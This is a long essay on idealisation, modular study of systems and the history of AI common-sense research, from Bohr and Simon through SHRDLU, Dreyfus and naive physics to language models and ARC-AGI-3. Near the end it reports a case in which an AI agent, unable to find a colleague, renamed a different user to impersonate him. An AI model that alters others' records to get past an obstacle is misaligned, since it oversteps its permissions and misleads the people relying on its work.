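McMullin's main example of adding back what a model leaves out is Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, in which an electron moves in fixed orbits around a nucleus. Bohr treated the nucleus as infinitely heavy and ignored relativity. Physicists could then correct these assumptions separately. The nucleus is about 1,836 times as heavy as the electron, and letting it move changes the predicted energies by about 0.05 per cent. Arnold Sommerfeld added relativity, which accounted for fine details in the light that hydrogen gives off. His version reduces to Bohr's if the electron moves slowly compared with light, which shows that Bohr's main results did not depend on ignoring relativity.

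Critics reply that few models have such a history. *Deidealization*, by Knuuttila and Morgan, argues that scientists more often start with a simple model and add to it than start from the real world and simplify it. When they start with a simple model, there is no fuller description to recover by reversing their steps. Angela Potochnik argues that scientists put little effort into removing idealisations, and that some are permanent.

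Luo and Chua concede that nobody ever has a complete description of anything, but they deny that a modeller needs one. She can check an assumption against a model that is less idealised in that one respect. Sommerfeld could establish where it is safe to ignore relativity without knowing anything about the inside of the proton. On this view, a modeller justifies an idealisation for a certain range of cases and finds that range by checking.

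This seems a reasonable standard, and a psychologist could often meet it. But the Bohr model shows that corrections can improve a model whose central assumption is wrong. Physicists corrected Bohr's model with some success for about a decade before they gave up the assumption that the electron follows a definite orbit. Similarly, a psychologist could start with a model in which people store memories like files in a cabinet, then add fatigue, distraction and mood. Each addition might improve her predictions even if nothing in the brain resembles a file.

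### Leaving out what makes no difference

A woman misses her train because she read the Sunday timetable on a Monday. Someone explaining this might assume that she walked to the station at a constant speed. The assumption is false, but it doesn't matter because the train left forty minutes before she arrived. Nobody needs to correct it later, as they would with a Galilean idealisation. It would matter if they were trying to explain why she arrived at 10.43 rather than 10.41.

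The philosopher Michael Strevens builds a general account of explanation on this idea. A causal factor makes a difference to an event if removing it from the correct causal model leaves a model that no longer implies the event. A full explanation contains all the factors that pass this test and no others. A modeller may therefore make false assumptions about the other factors, and these assumptions can even be informative. For example, physicists often assume that gas molecules never collide when explaining why doubling the pressure on a gas at constant temperature halves its volume. The molecules do collide, but a thin gas behaves as if they did not, and on Strevens's account the assumption is a way of pointing this out.

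Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober offer a more practical test, in which an idealisation is harmless if correcting it would make little difference to the predicted value. The test works well for a model with one false assumption, but less well for a model with several. Suppose a psychologist predicts how long a shopper takes to choose a jar of jam. She assumes that he compares all 40 jars and spends a tenth of a second on each, which makes 4 seconds. In fact he looks at 8 jars for half a second each, which is also 4 seconds. If she corrects only the number of jars, her prediction falls to 0.8 seconds. If she corrects only the time per jar, it rises to 20 seconds. Both assumptions therefore fail the test, even though together they produce the correct prediction.

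Strevens could fairly say that this model predicts the shopper's behaviour without explaining it, but the example still shows that researchers can't always judge a model's assumptions one at a time. In *Models Don’t Decompose That Way*, Rice (2019) argues that many philosophers take for granted that researchers can. These philosophers assume that the real system divides into features that matter and features that don't, that the model divides into accurate and inaccurate parts, and that the accurate parts correspond to the features that matter.

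### Models that are wrong throughout

Rice's best biological example is the eider, a sea duck that dives for mussels around the edge of the Arctic ice. Diving is most profitable when the current is slack, in the middle of the tidal cycle, but the ducks often dive most at the beginning and end, when the current is strong. Heath and colleagues modelled a cycle of 372 minutes in one-minute steps. In each step, a duck could rest on the water, dive, or climb onto the ice, and its best choice depended on the current, its stomach contents and its energy reserves. The strategy that gained the most energy over the whole cycle matched the ducks' behaviour better than simpler models that considered only the time available or only the profitability of diving.

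Biologists use models like this to show that natural selection produced a behaviour. The models typically assume an infinite population, offspring that exactly resemble their parents, and pressures that never change. They also treat energy gained as a measure of reproductive success. These assumptions are false of real selection, the factor that is supposed to make the difference, so the falsehoods are not confined to irrelevant details. Biologists cannot simply drop them, because assuming an infinite population lets them ignore chance and calculate a definite best strategy. Rice concludes that the model is a *holistic distortion*, which misrepresents its target throughout and cannot be divided into a true part and a false part.

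A defender of Strevens could reply that the tendency of ducks which gained more energy to leave more descendants may be enough to explain the diving. Population size and the exactness of inheritance may make no difference to that tendency. This is plausible for eiders, but it needs evidence. A biologist could simulate finite populations with imperfect inheritance and see whether the same diving pattern still evolves. If it does, much of the distortion was harmless, although nobody could have known this from the list of assumptions alone.

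Rice and the philosopher Robert Batterman think that a model can explain something without representing the important causes accurately. Physicists can reproduce many patterns of fluid flow with imaginary particles that move only along the lines of a hexagonal grid. When particles meet and their momenta cancel out, they turn by 60 degrees. Real fluids do not behave this way at the microscopic level, but the model is still informative because physicists can show mathematically that most microscopic details do not affect the large-scale behaviour. Very different systems can therefore behave alike, which is called *universality*. This allows physicists to use the simplest of these systems to study the others.

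Some of these methods require a system with infinitely many particles. A small example shows why. Imagine *N* tiny magnets locked together so that they all point up or all point down. In a field of strength *x*, in suitable units, their average direction is

tanh(*Nx*),

where 1 means always up and −1 means always down. With 10 magnets, a field of 0.01 gives an average of only 0.10. With 1,000 magnets, the same field gives an average of almost exactly 1. The curve becomes steeper around *x* = 0 as *N* grows, but it never becomes a sudden jump unless *N* is infinite. If a physicist wants to explain a jump, the infinity does not look like an irrelevant detail.

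Luo and Chua think that later work has largely answered this worry. In the case of the magnets, a visible piece of iron contains so many atoms that no instrument could distinguish the steep curve from a jump, so the infinite system is an excellent approximation to the finite one. Rice's argument is stronger when nobody has shown that the idealised system and the real one behave alike.

Psychologists have few mathematical methods for proving that a detail is irrelevant, so they usually have to vary it and see what happens. Fitts's law has held for several pointing devices, which is good evidence that it doesn't depend much on the device, but weaker evidence that it will hold for a device nobody has tested.

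### Parts that affect each other slowly

A researcher may be able to study one part of a system alone, even when the rest of the system has important effects on it, if those effects arrive slowly. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) imagines a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms let a little through, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first, every cubicle has a different temperature. A few hours later, the cubicles within each room are almost equally warm, but the rooms may still differ a good deal. After several days, the temperature is nearly the same throughout the building.

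Simon calls such a system *nearly decomposable* because its parts interact weakly but not negligibly. Each part behaves almost independently of the others over a short time, and over a long time it depends on them only through some overall quantity. In the building, that quantity is the average temperature of each room, so after a few hours one thermometer per room is enough.

Four cubicles in a row are enough to see how this works. Let *A* and *B* be the temperatures of two cubicles in one room, and *C* and *D* those of two cubicles in the next. Heat flows between neighbours in proportion to the difference in temperature. The links inside each room have a strength of 1, and the link through the wall has a strength of ε:

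d*A*/d*t* = *B* − *A*

d*B*/d*t* = (*A* − *B*) + ε(*C* − *B*)

d*C*/d*t* = ε(*B* − *C*) + (*D* − *C*)

d*D*/d*t* = *C* − *D*

Any set of temperature differences in this row is a mixture of three patterns, and each pattern fades at its own constant rate. The rates are 2 and (1 + ε) ± √(1 + ε²). If *t* is in minutes, a difference that fades at a rate of 2 halves in about 21 seconds, and one that fades at 0.01 takes more than an hour.

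| Strength of the link through the wall | Slowest rate | Other two rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.00 and 2.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 2.00 and 2.10 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 2.00 and 3.41 |

Suppose the two cubicles in the first room start at 30 and 10 degrees, the two in the second start at 20 and 0, and the link through the wall has a strength of 0.01. After two minutes the cubicles are at about 20.2, 19.7, 10.3 and 9.8 degrees. Someone who ignored the second room when predicting the first room's temperatures would be wrong by less than a tenth of a degree. After 100 minutes, however, the first room has cooled to 16.9 degrees, and she would still predict 20.

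If the link through the wall is as strong as the others, the temperatures after two minutes are about 18.4, 16.4, 13.6 and 11.6. The person who ignored the second room is wrong by nearly 2 degrees about one cubicle and by more than 3 about the other. Waiting doesn't help her, because by the time a room could reach its own balance, too much heat has passed between the rooms for her to ignore its neighbour.

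### Why near-decomposability might be common

Simon admits that near-decomposability is a "rather strong property" that very few conceivable systems have. He nevertheless believes that it is common in nature, partly because of how complex things form. In his parable, two watchmakers build watches of 1,000 parts, and the telephone keeps interrupting them. Tempus's unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down. Hora makes stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of those into a watch, so he loses little work when he is interrupted. If there is a 1 per cent chance of an interruption each time a part is added, Simon estimates that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora, though an exact calculation gives about 2,000. Evolution should likewise reach complex forms much sooner if there are stable intermediate forms.

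The parable explains why complex things might consist of units, but not why those units should affect each other only weakly once assembled. In a finished mechanical watch, the wheels from Hora's separate units mesh, so if one stops, the others stop too.

Simon also considers the possibility that scientists find nearly decomposable systems everywhere because those are the ones they can understand. Important systems that are complex but not built from nested parts, if any exist, may largely escape human observation and understanding because the calculations would be too much for anyone. He leaves open how much this explains.

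Even a weak link can sometimes have a large effect. *Simon on complexity* (2013) points out that Simon's original article doesn't cover non-linear systems, in which small differences at the start can lead to large differences later. In the building, heat flow is proportional to the temperature difference, so a small leak does little in a short time. But a disturbance of size 0.01 that doubles every minute exceeds 1 within seven minutes.

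People often respond strongly to weak physical signals. A faint smell of gas carries almost no energy, but it can change what a person does for the next hour. Distance within the brain is also an unreliable guide to how strongly two parts interact. Simon himself remarks that nerve cells, like telephone wires, allow strong and very specific interactions between distant places.

### Clean theories and messy ones

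Some parts of the mind seem to be separable in Simon's sense. A reader recognises a printed word in a fraction of a second, whereas her mood usually changes over minutes or hours, so a psychologist studying word recognition can reasonably treat her mood as fixed. The psychologist can't treat the preceding word this way, because people tend to recognise "butter" faster just after reading "bread".

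Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that some of the problems a mind has to solve have what he calls a Type 1 theory, which a researcher can state entirely at the level of computation and which needs to be found only once. His example is the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into simple waves. There is one mathematical theory of it and several ways of carrying it out, including a fast computer procedure and an arrangement of lenses.

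Other problems may have only a Type 2 theory. Many processes act at once to solve them, and their "interaction is its own simplest description". Marr suggested that protein folding, in which a long chain of molecules bends into a particular shape, might be an example. Only a few of the forces on the chain matter at any moment, but those few are decisive, and most of the forces matter at some stage. A minimalist could therefore leave out little. A Galilean could still study the forces separately, and the most promising work of the 1970s combined them in a detailed simulation. But a researcher who has to run the whole simulation to get an answer is no longer studying a part in isolation.

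Extremely complex models later succeeded at predicting the shapes of proteins, which fits Marr's suggestion but doesn't prove it. As he pointed out, failing to find a clean theory doesn't show that there is none. He worried that a large program might solve a problem while burying the key to a simple theory under a "mound of small administrative decisions".

Marr saw the opposite danger too. The vision scientist Béla Julesz had proposed that people can tell two textures apart only if they differ in certain simple statistics. These describe how bright the points in an image are and how the brightness of one point relates to that of another. The theory was elegant and fitted much of the evidence, but Julesz himself found textures that differ in these statistics and still look the same to people. Marr preferred an untidy explanation in which many small processes group the marks in an image, and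 some of these processes have seemingly arbitrary biases towards vertical or horizontal arrangements. He also warned researchers not to look for Julesz's statistics in higher forms of thinking merely because they predict so much about texture.

Marr thought that English grammar might turn out the same way. The linguist Noam Chomsky was looking for an abstract theory of grammar, but Marr suspected that such a theory might only approximate a set of conventions for turning complicated thoughts into a string of words. Marr allowed for a range of cases between the two types. The cubicles do too, since the link through the wall can have any strength.

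A process can be messy inside and still be fairly separate from other processes. Marr doubted that a single theory could explain how people distinguish an object from its background, because the task seems to draw on many different facts about how matter holds together. Yet he expected the visual system to be roughly modular, with separate processes for motion, depth and colour, because evolution could then add a new ability without disturbing the old ones. A researcher might therefore study how people pick out a vase against patterned wallpaper without studying language or memory, even if her theory ends up being a long list of tricks.

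Marr advised researchers to begin with the problems that probably have a clean theory, and he found many of these in the early stages of vision. This is a sensible research plan, but if researchers choose problems because they look separable, their results are weak evidence of how much of the mind is separable.

Studying one part in isolation is harder to justify when the relevant facts could come from anywhere, as the philosopher Jerry Fodor thought they could whenever a person decides what to believe. Marr gives an example in which a fly buzzes irritatingly on a window-pane and John picks up the newspaper. Readers conclude at once that John means to kill the fly, and they would be less sure if he had picked up the telephone. To reach this conclusion, they have to think of a newspaper as light and flexible, with a large surface. In another story it might matter that people read newspapers,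 or that paper burns. As with the protein, only a few facts count at any moment, and the reader can't tell beforehand which. A model that left out the fact that paper burns would work for this story but fail for one in which John wanted to light a fire with the newspaper.

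## Whether common sense can be studied in small artificial worlds

Many AI researchers of the 1960s and early 1970s avoided having to work out beforehand which facts about everyday things, such as newspapers, would matter. They wrote programs for *microworlds* instead. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, the philosopher Dreyfus (2007) describes these as artificial situations where the programmer has settled in advance the few features that could be relevant.

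Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert (1970), who ran the AI laboratory at MIT, used their *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* to compare a microworld to a fairyland, so simplified that almost any statement about it would be false of the real world. They still wanted to build a collection of microworlds. Like Galileo, they hoped to start with something manageable and put the complications back later, by making each microworld more realistic and joining it to others.

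### SHRDLU

The best-known program of this kind is SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT around 1970. Its world was a simulated table with coloured blocks and pyramids, a box and one robot arm. A user typed requests in ordinary English. If she asked for a red block with something on top of it, the program first made the arm clear the block. If she told it to find a block taller than the one the arm was holding and put it into the box, the program interpreted "it" as the taller block. If she asked why it had moved something, it named the goal the move served. She could also define a "steeple" as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, and then tell the program to build one.

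Few programs of the time could do anything comparable, and SHRDLU could do it because its world was so small. The program had a complete list of the objects on the table, so it could check all of them when it searched for what might be in its way. Nothing rolled away, broke or leaned against anything else, and a block stayed where it was until the arm moved it.

The user could tell SHRDLU that she owned the blocks that were not red. If she then asked whether she owned anything in the box, it answered correctly. Herbert Simon, who was generally optimistic about AI, pointed out that for SHRDLU an owned block was just one with a tag on it. A person who owns a block may sell or lend it, and can object if someone takes it. SHRDLU could not connect ownership with any of this, because its world had no selling, lending or taking.

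### Dreyfus's objection

Hubert Dreyfus thought that cases like ownership were typical of everyday life, and that adding more facts to the table would not help. He set out the objection with his brother Stuart, an engineer, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988). The brothers accept that physicists often build up a theory from simple, isolated systems. This works in physics because the same laws hold in the part and in the whole, as with Galileo's falling stone.

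The brothers then distinguish a *universe*, which is a set of related facts, from a *world*, which is an organised body of objects, purposes, skills and practices within which people's activities make sense. The theatre and business are both worlds. To understand a theatre ticket, someone must already understand buying, promising, queueing and sitting quietly in the dark, none of which is particular to the theatre. The theatre is therefore a local elaboration of an everyday life that people already share, rather than one of the components that make up that life.

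Their argument against microworlds can be put like this:

1. A modeller can combine models of the parts into a model of the whole only if the parts are what they are independently of the whole.
2. Things in everyday situations are what they are because of a shared background of purposes and practices.
3. A microworld leaves out that background.
4. Therefore no combination of microworlds amounts to the everyday world.

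The third premise is true by design, and the first is close to what Galilean idealisation requires. Most of the dispute is about the second. A programmer might accept it and propose to write down the background as well. The philosopher Edmund Husserl believed that the background was a very complex system of beliefs that someone could in principle make explicit. He spent twenty-five years on the components of people's ideas of ordinary objects, but kept having to include more of people's everyday understanding. At seventy-five, he called the work an "infinite task".

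Dreyfus and Dreyfus suspect that the background is not a set of beliefs. A child who plays with water and sand every day for several years may learn to recognise typical cases and respond to them skilfully without a theory of liquids. If so, the programmer would have nothing to write down. The brothers present this as a possibility and support it mainly with AI's record up to 1988. In 2007, Hubert Dreyfus still maintained that the microworlds had no successful follow-ups.

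The argument seems stronger for some parts of common sense than for others. Ownership depends entirely on law and custom. The fact that a loose string can't hold up a plant seems to depend much less on human practices, so a microworld of string and stakes should be easier to extend than one that includes owners.

### Relevance and the whole system of beliefs

Minsky proposed getting beyond microworlds with the *frame*, a stored description of a typical situation, such as a child's birthday party, that lists what normally matters in it. Dreyfus objected that a program has to recognise that it is at a birthday party before it can use the right frame. If it needs another frame for that, it faces the same problem again. He also objected to the rules inside the frames, one of which was roughly that a child who already has a certain toy won't want another as a present. Dreyfus (1998), in *Lecture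 by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98*, observed that this is false of marbles and cookies, and that these exceptions have exceptions, such as a child who has too many marbles.

Jerry Fodor gave a more systematic account of the difficulty in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He thought that perception consists largely of modules, which use only a restricted store of information. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, the arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even to someone who has just measured them. Her knowledge of the lines doesn't affect the process that makes them look that way, so a scientist can study processes like this one in isolation.

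Fodor argued that deciding what to believe is different because it has two properties. It is *isotropic*, meaning that any belief may turn out to bear on any other, as facts about newspapers did in the story of John and the fly. It is also *Quinean*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, meaning that how well a belief is supported depends on the whole system of beliefs. Suppose a gardener's plant is wilting, and either overwatering or a poisoner would explain it. She prefers overwatering, partly because believing in a poisoner would force her to change her mind about so much else. She can't discover this by examining either explanation alone.

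Together, these properties make the search for relevant facts very long. A person with 1,000 beliefs could check them one at a time. But if a belief sometimes matters only in combination with another, there are 499,500 pairs to check, and people have far more than 1,000 beliefs. SHRDLU avoided the problem because its list of facts was short and nothing could be added from outside. Fodor concluded that the more global a mental process is, the less anybody understands it.

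Fodor thought that people store beliefs and reason by computing with them, while Dreyfus doubted that everyday skill involves stored beliefs at all. Yet both give a reason to expect that success on the table of blocks will not carry over to a kitchen.

People are also worse at finding relevant beliefs than Fodor's description might suggest. Davis and Marcus (2014), in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models*, retell an anecdote by the psychologist Rebecca Lawson, an experienced scuba diver. She swam to a boat to fetch lead belts for herself and two friends, put one on, took one in each hand, slipped into the water and sank. She knew that the belts were heavy and that her own was just enough to balance her suit, but she didn't think of this until she was on the bottom of the harbour. A model of human common sense therefore only has to find relevant beliefs about as often as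 people do, which may be much easier than finding every one.

### Papert's and McCarthy's replies

Papert had attacked Dreyfus years earlier. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968) is a bad-tempered memo replying to papers that Dreyfus wrote between 1965 and 1967, but some of its points also apply to the later argument. One is that Dreyfus treated the failure of a particular method as evidence that no method could work. Papert's example is searching a long list. Dreyfus wrote as if a computer had to check the items one by one, which takes too long. But someone looking up a word in a dictionary of 60,000 words can open it in the middle, discard the half that can't contain the word, and repeat, which takes at most 16 looks.

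Papert also complained that Dreyfus ignored the size of computers. A task too much for the machines of 1960 might be easy for one with a million times the capacity, and phrases like "an infinity of facts" hid the question of how many facts people really know. He didn't think introspection settled anything either. An engineer can't learn anything about how a machine could play chess from the fact that a human player doesn't feel as if she is calculating.

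These replies work well against a claim of impossibility, but less well against the regress of frames. Searching a dictionary by halving it works because the words are already in alphabetical order, and nobody knows how to order facts by their relevance to situations that haven't happened yet.

John McCarthy, who had proposed in 1958 to give computers common sense using formal logic, replied to an earlier text by the brothers that contained a similar passage about the child and the liquids. In *Reply to Dreyfus's*, McCarthy (1986) agreed that the problem of common-sense knowledge was unsolved, but pointed out that this does not make it unsolvable: "It's just a fact that science takes a long time." Researchers had stated the problem in the 1950s, but no one formalised the kind of reasoning in which a person withdraws a conclusion after learning more until the late 1970s.

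McCarthy also questioned whether the child with the water could do without a theory. If she responds to *typical* cases, she has to treat a new puddle as the same kind of thing as an old one, and he couldn't see how this differed from the generality that a theory provides. To recognise the similarity, she would also have to match the parts of one situation with those of another.

His last point was about combining information. Sherlock Holmes knows that the dog did not bark in the night and that the horse trainer was the dog's master, and he infers that the trainer took the horse. A detective who had only learned a separate skilled response to each typical situation would have no obvious way to combine the two facts, which is easy to do in logic. This seems to be a real gap in the brothers' proposal, though it concerns reasoning from facts already picked out, and Holmes first had to notice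 that the dog's silence was worth thinking about.

### Formalising the whole of everyday physics

Neither reply shows that microworlds can be combined into a model of the everyday world, but McCarthy did not particularly need them to be, since his programme was to write down common sense directly. In "The Naive Physics Manifesto" (1978), Pat Hayes took up the part of that programme about physical things. Davis's "The Naive Physics Perplex" (1998) describes the plan and compares it with the study of microworlds.

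Hayes wanted a formal theory of what ordinary people know about the physical world. He wanted it to be *thorough*, covering the whole range of everyday physical phenomena, and to have *fidelity*, meaning a reasonable amount of detail. It should also be *dense*, with many facts for each concept, because a concept that appears in only one or two statements could mean almost anything. Finally, it should be *uniform*, written entirely in one formal language with a clear meaning. A committee would divide the work into clusters of closely connected concepts, such as liquids, support, or inside and outside, and meet now and then to fit the clusters together.

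Hayes wanted nobody to write a program until the theory was largely complete. He feared that a working program would mislead its author into thinking its knowledge was right, and that the shortcuts needed to make it run would make that knowledge worse. His worry applies quite well to SHRDLU.

The committee never met. Davis blames this mostly on the size of the project, but he also thinks Hayes's target was unclear. It is hard to say whether naive physics includes "surface area" or the difference between heat and temperature. Hayes told him about a two-hour argument over whether a picture on the wall of a room is *in* the room. People's everyday beliefs may also contradict each other, and no ordinary logic can hold contradictory beliefs in one theory.

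Davis's own test of understanding uses the example of a gardener who ties a plant to a stake with string. He argues that explaining the staking proves little, because someone could have prepared the explanation in advance. He therefore asks what would happen if the gardener used a rubber band, if she laid the ends of the string side by side without tying them, if the string were much longer than the distance to the stake, or if the stake were also made of string. There are too many such questions to prepare for, but anyone who understands the staking can say something sensible about nearly all of them.

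Questions about a staked plant in the wind rarely require a numerical answer, but they involve materials that scientists treat separately. The wind is a gas, the stem bends a little, the stake hardly bends at all, and the soil gives way as the stake is pushed in and then holds it in place. A microworld of rigid objects includes the stake but leaves out the wind, the stem and the soil.

Davis nevertheless prefers a modified form of microworld. The researcher picks a small range of physical behaviour, collects inferences about it that are both correct and obvious to everyone, and builds a formal model in which those inferences follow. The model doesn't have to use ordinary people's concepts, as long as it leads to their conclusions. Unlike the microworlds of the 1970s, his are not meant for testing search or planning.

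Cookie dough shows what she gains. Everyone who bakes knows that the thinner you roll the dough, the more cookies you get. A follower of Hayes has to decide whether this is a basic fact of naive physics or follows from deeper ones, and whether the deeper ones are still naive. Davis can simply use the most general rule that is useful. If the dough has a volume *V*, is rolled to a thickness *t*, and each cookie takes up an area *a* including scraps, the number of cookies is

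*N* = *V*/(*at*).

With 600 cubic centimetres of dough and 30 square centimetres per cookie, the baker gets 20 cookies if they are 1 centimetre thick and 40 if they are half a centimetre thick. For the same reason, a tin of paint covers a large wall only thinly.

| | Hayes's single theory | Davis's microworlds |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | The theory contains what people believe | Obvious conclusions follow from the model |
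| Main advantages | A correct statement stays correct as the theory grows, and the work has an end | Each model is consistent and clear, and can be close to a practical use |
| Main difficulties | Nobody can say exactly what belongs in it | There are endless possible microworlds, and they are hard to join together |

Davis criticises his own method for omitting the causal order in the baker's rule, in which the baker chooses the thickness and the number of cookies results from her choice. The cookie formula would hold just as well for someone who pressed 40 finished cookies together into a lump. Models of this kind also favour what is easy to define. Everyone knows that cutting a thing through the middle will probably ruin it, but whether it is ruined depends on what it is for, and a geometrical model of cutting leaves that out.

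He also has trouble saying what a program with common sense only about cutting should do. Machinists have better programs for predicting shapes, and difficult questions about cutting seldom come up in novels or newspapers. So the researcher has no natural supply of problems and has to judge her progress largely by her own taste.

### Cutting a piece of string

Davis built a theory of cutting and a theory of string, but for years he could not combine them to his satisfaction. In the theory of cutting, a blade destroys whatever material it passes through, and an object becomes two when what remains is no longer connected. The same few rules cover slicing, stabbing and filing.

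In the theory of string, a string is a flexible tube with a fixed length and a circular cross-section. It moves continuously and can't pass through itself or anything else. Davis could prove from this that two linked loops can't be separated while both stay closed.

When a string is cut halfway through, its cross-section at the cut is a half circle. The theory of string does not allow half circles, so by its rules the object is no longer a string. Davis considers saying that nobody cares what happens during the cut, but people do assume a good deal about it. They would care very much if a string gave off poison while someone was cutting it.

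He could also stipulate that a string falls in two as soon as the blade touches it. That is false, but it gives the right result for nearly every finished cut and goes wrong when somebody stops halfway. If he instead allowed strings of any shape, the theory would have to deal with twisting, which is invisible in a round string, and with the fact that a flat shoelace won't wind neatly in its own plane. Nobody thinks about these complications when cutting a parcel open.

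This is a small confirmation of the difficulty that Dreyfus predicted, and it arises without money, theatres or any other human institution. The two theories fail to combine because each uses a simplification suited to its own problems. Treating every string as a uniform tube works for wire, braid and thread as long as their internal structure doesn't matter, but it does matter when a knife cuts them. Davis sees three ways to combine the theories but dislikes the drawbacks of each.

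He suspects that a program with common sense would eventually need something like Hayes's single theory, because he knows of no case in which everyday reasoning has to combine two conflicting models. Scientists do combine such models when they calculate the tides, treating the Earth as a point to work out its orbit and then as a solid body with oceans. For now, though, he thinks it is best to build more and richer microworlds.

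### Choosing the right simplification

Even a complete library of microworlds would need someone to decide which one to use. Davis and Marcus make this point about the theory that people have a "physics engine" in their heads, like the software that moves objects in a video game. According to this theory, when people look at a tower of blocks, they run several quick simulations from slightly different starting positions and predict what happens in most of them. The theory fits people's judgements about falling towers well.

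Every simulation idealises, however, and Davis and Marcus use a weight swinging on a string to show how many choices this involves. The modeller can use two dimensions or three. She can treat the weight as a point, a rigid body or an elastic one, and the string as a limit on the weight's path, a thin curve or a thick flexible object. She can treat cutting the string as instantaneous or as taking time, and include or ignore friction and air resistance. Those options alone make 72 combinations. A point on a fixed path is fine for an ordinary swing but useless if the string gets tangled. Always using the most realistic model runs into the same trouble as Levins's brute force models.

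So choosing an idealisation already requires some grasp of what matters in the situation. The regress that arose for frames also arises for simulations. It is harmless for a scientist, who can use her common sense to choose, but it is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to explain common sense as a collection of idealised models.

Davis and Marcus also doubt that people simulate as much as the theory requires. Anyone can infer that an eel in a closed tank will still be there in a minute from the rule that things in a closed container stay in it, without knowing how eels swim. People also make errors that blurred eyesight can't explain. They judge falling towers well but make systematic mistakes about balance beams, which obey the same laws. When the string of a swinging pendulum is cut, they are fairly good at placing a bucket to catch the weight and very bad at drawing its path.

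Perhaps people learn from long experience how to choose a suitable simplification, much as engineers learn useful approximations. That would stop the regress, because the choice would no longer depend on a further rule. It would also mean that a researcher could not supply the choice by hand.

### Learning from broad data

When Davis described his method in 1998, a colleague told him that it lacked a step for learning all this knowledge automatically. Davis agreed, and added that he found the idea "too terrifying to contemplate". The computer scientist Richard Sutton recommended more or less that step in his essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019). He argued that over seventy years of AI research, building in human knowledge had helped at first and then held researchers back, while general methods that use growing computing power, mainly search and learning, had eventually worked better. His examples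 were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

Sutton's advice applies directly to Hayes and Davis. He thought that the contents of minds were hopelessly complex, and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space or objects and build in only the methods that can discover such things. This view was closer to Dreyfus's than to McCarthy's, though Sutton, unlike Dreyfus, expected machines to make the discoveries.

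Dreyfus and Dreyfus also had doubts about learning. A neural network has to generalise from its examples, but the examples never determine how it should. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 8 may continue with 16, because each is double the last, or with 14, because the gaps are 2, 4 and 6. People tend to agree on which continuation is sensible. The brothers suspected that a network would share this judgement only if it had something like a human's needs, emotions and body.

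Hector Levesque proposed a loose test of this question, the Winograd Schema Challenge, which he named after an example in Winograd's work. In a typical question, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because *it* is too big, and the reader has to say what "it" refers to. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Levesque and his colleagues, including Davis, hoped that a program could not answer such questions from statistics about words and would need to know something about fitting things into suitcases.

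In a 2016 contest, the best program answered 58 per cent of a set of similar questions correctly. By 2019, language models (neural networks trained to predict words in huge collections of text) were scoring about 90 per cent on the original challenge after extra training on tens of thousands of questions of the same type. "The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge", a later paper co-written by several of the challenge's designers, accepted that machines had passed the test but denied that this showed common sense.

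Davis had noticed the underlying problem in 1998, long before anyone passed, although raising it afterwards can look like changing the standard. His example was a recipe that tells the reader to roll out the dough with a rolling pin and then cut it with a cutter. Everyone takes "it" to be the dough, but it isn't clear whether that's because a rolling pin is hard to cut, because people seldom cut one, or because cutting one wouldn't help make cookies. A right answer doesn't show which of these reasons a reader relied on, or whether she relied on any. Variant questions are a better test because a reader with the wrong reason will eventually answer one incorrectly.

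Minsky used to make a similar complaint about string, saying in an interview for Web of Stories that no program really understood why you can pull something with a string but not push it. A taut string can't get longer, so when you pull it, whatever is tied to it has to follow or the string breaks, whereas a string curls up when pushed. A language model can now recite this explanation, so explanations alone have become a poor test, as Davis warned they would.

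Davis and Marcus made the sceptics' case at the end of 2024 in *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later*. They admitted that newer models no longer made the mistakes they had collected from GPT-3 in 2020, but said new mistakes kept turning up as developers fixed the old ones. One 2024 model wrote as if an astronaut on the far side of the Moon could see the Earth, and confused a pendulum's upswing with its downswing.

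Such examples show that a model is unreliable but not how often it fails, because the testers were looking for failures. Companies have also replaced the tested models several times since, so the examples are weak evidence about the systems of 2026. People make mistakes about pendulums too, so a kind of error that hardly any person makes would be stronger evidence.

One case that Davis and Marcus report may be of that kind. Researchers had built a simulated company in which AI agents did office work, such as arranging meetings and reimbursing travel. The best agent completed 24 per cent of the tasks. Another agent had to ask a certain colleague a question on the company's chat system but couldn't find him, so it changed a different user's name to his. The agent seems to have treated being that colleague as a matter of having the right label, much as SHRDLU treated owning a block.

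### ARC-AGI-3

Microworlds have returned as tests of systems that have learned from broad data. ARC-AGI, which François Chollet introduced in 2019, originally consisted of puzzles with coloured grids. Its third version, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of small games without instructions. The player has to learn the controls, the rules and the goal by trial and error. The tests assume only very basic concepts, such as object and number, and deliberately exclude language and facts about the world.

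The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that people can solve all of the games. When it released them in March 2026, the best AI model scored below 1 per cent. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached about 30 per cent. In September, the foundation published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

The two scores differ because of the *harness*, the software that passes the game to the model and carries out its moves. The foundation got the lower score with a standard harness that is the same for every company's model, and it regards this score as the one to compare with others. It got the higher score using a harness with features that OpenAI had designed to manage what information stays available to the model during a game. So even in a world this small, the result depends a good deal on the software around the model.

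OpenAI said Astra had saturated the test. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra has human-like general intelligence. The rise from under 1 per cent to 62.7 per cent in six months is good evidence that AI systems have become much better at working out the rules of an unfamiliar small world. But the foundation's caution seems right, because each game has a fixed set of rules that its designer chose, and a player can win every game without knowing, for example, that a cobweb is too weak to hold up a plant.

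## The case for modelling whole systems

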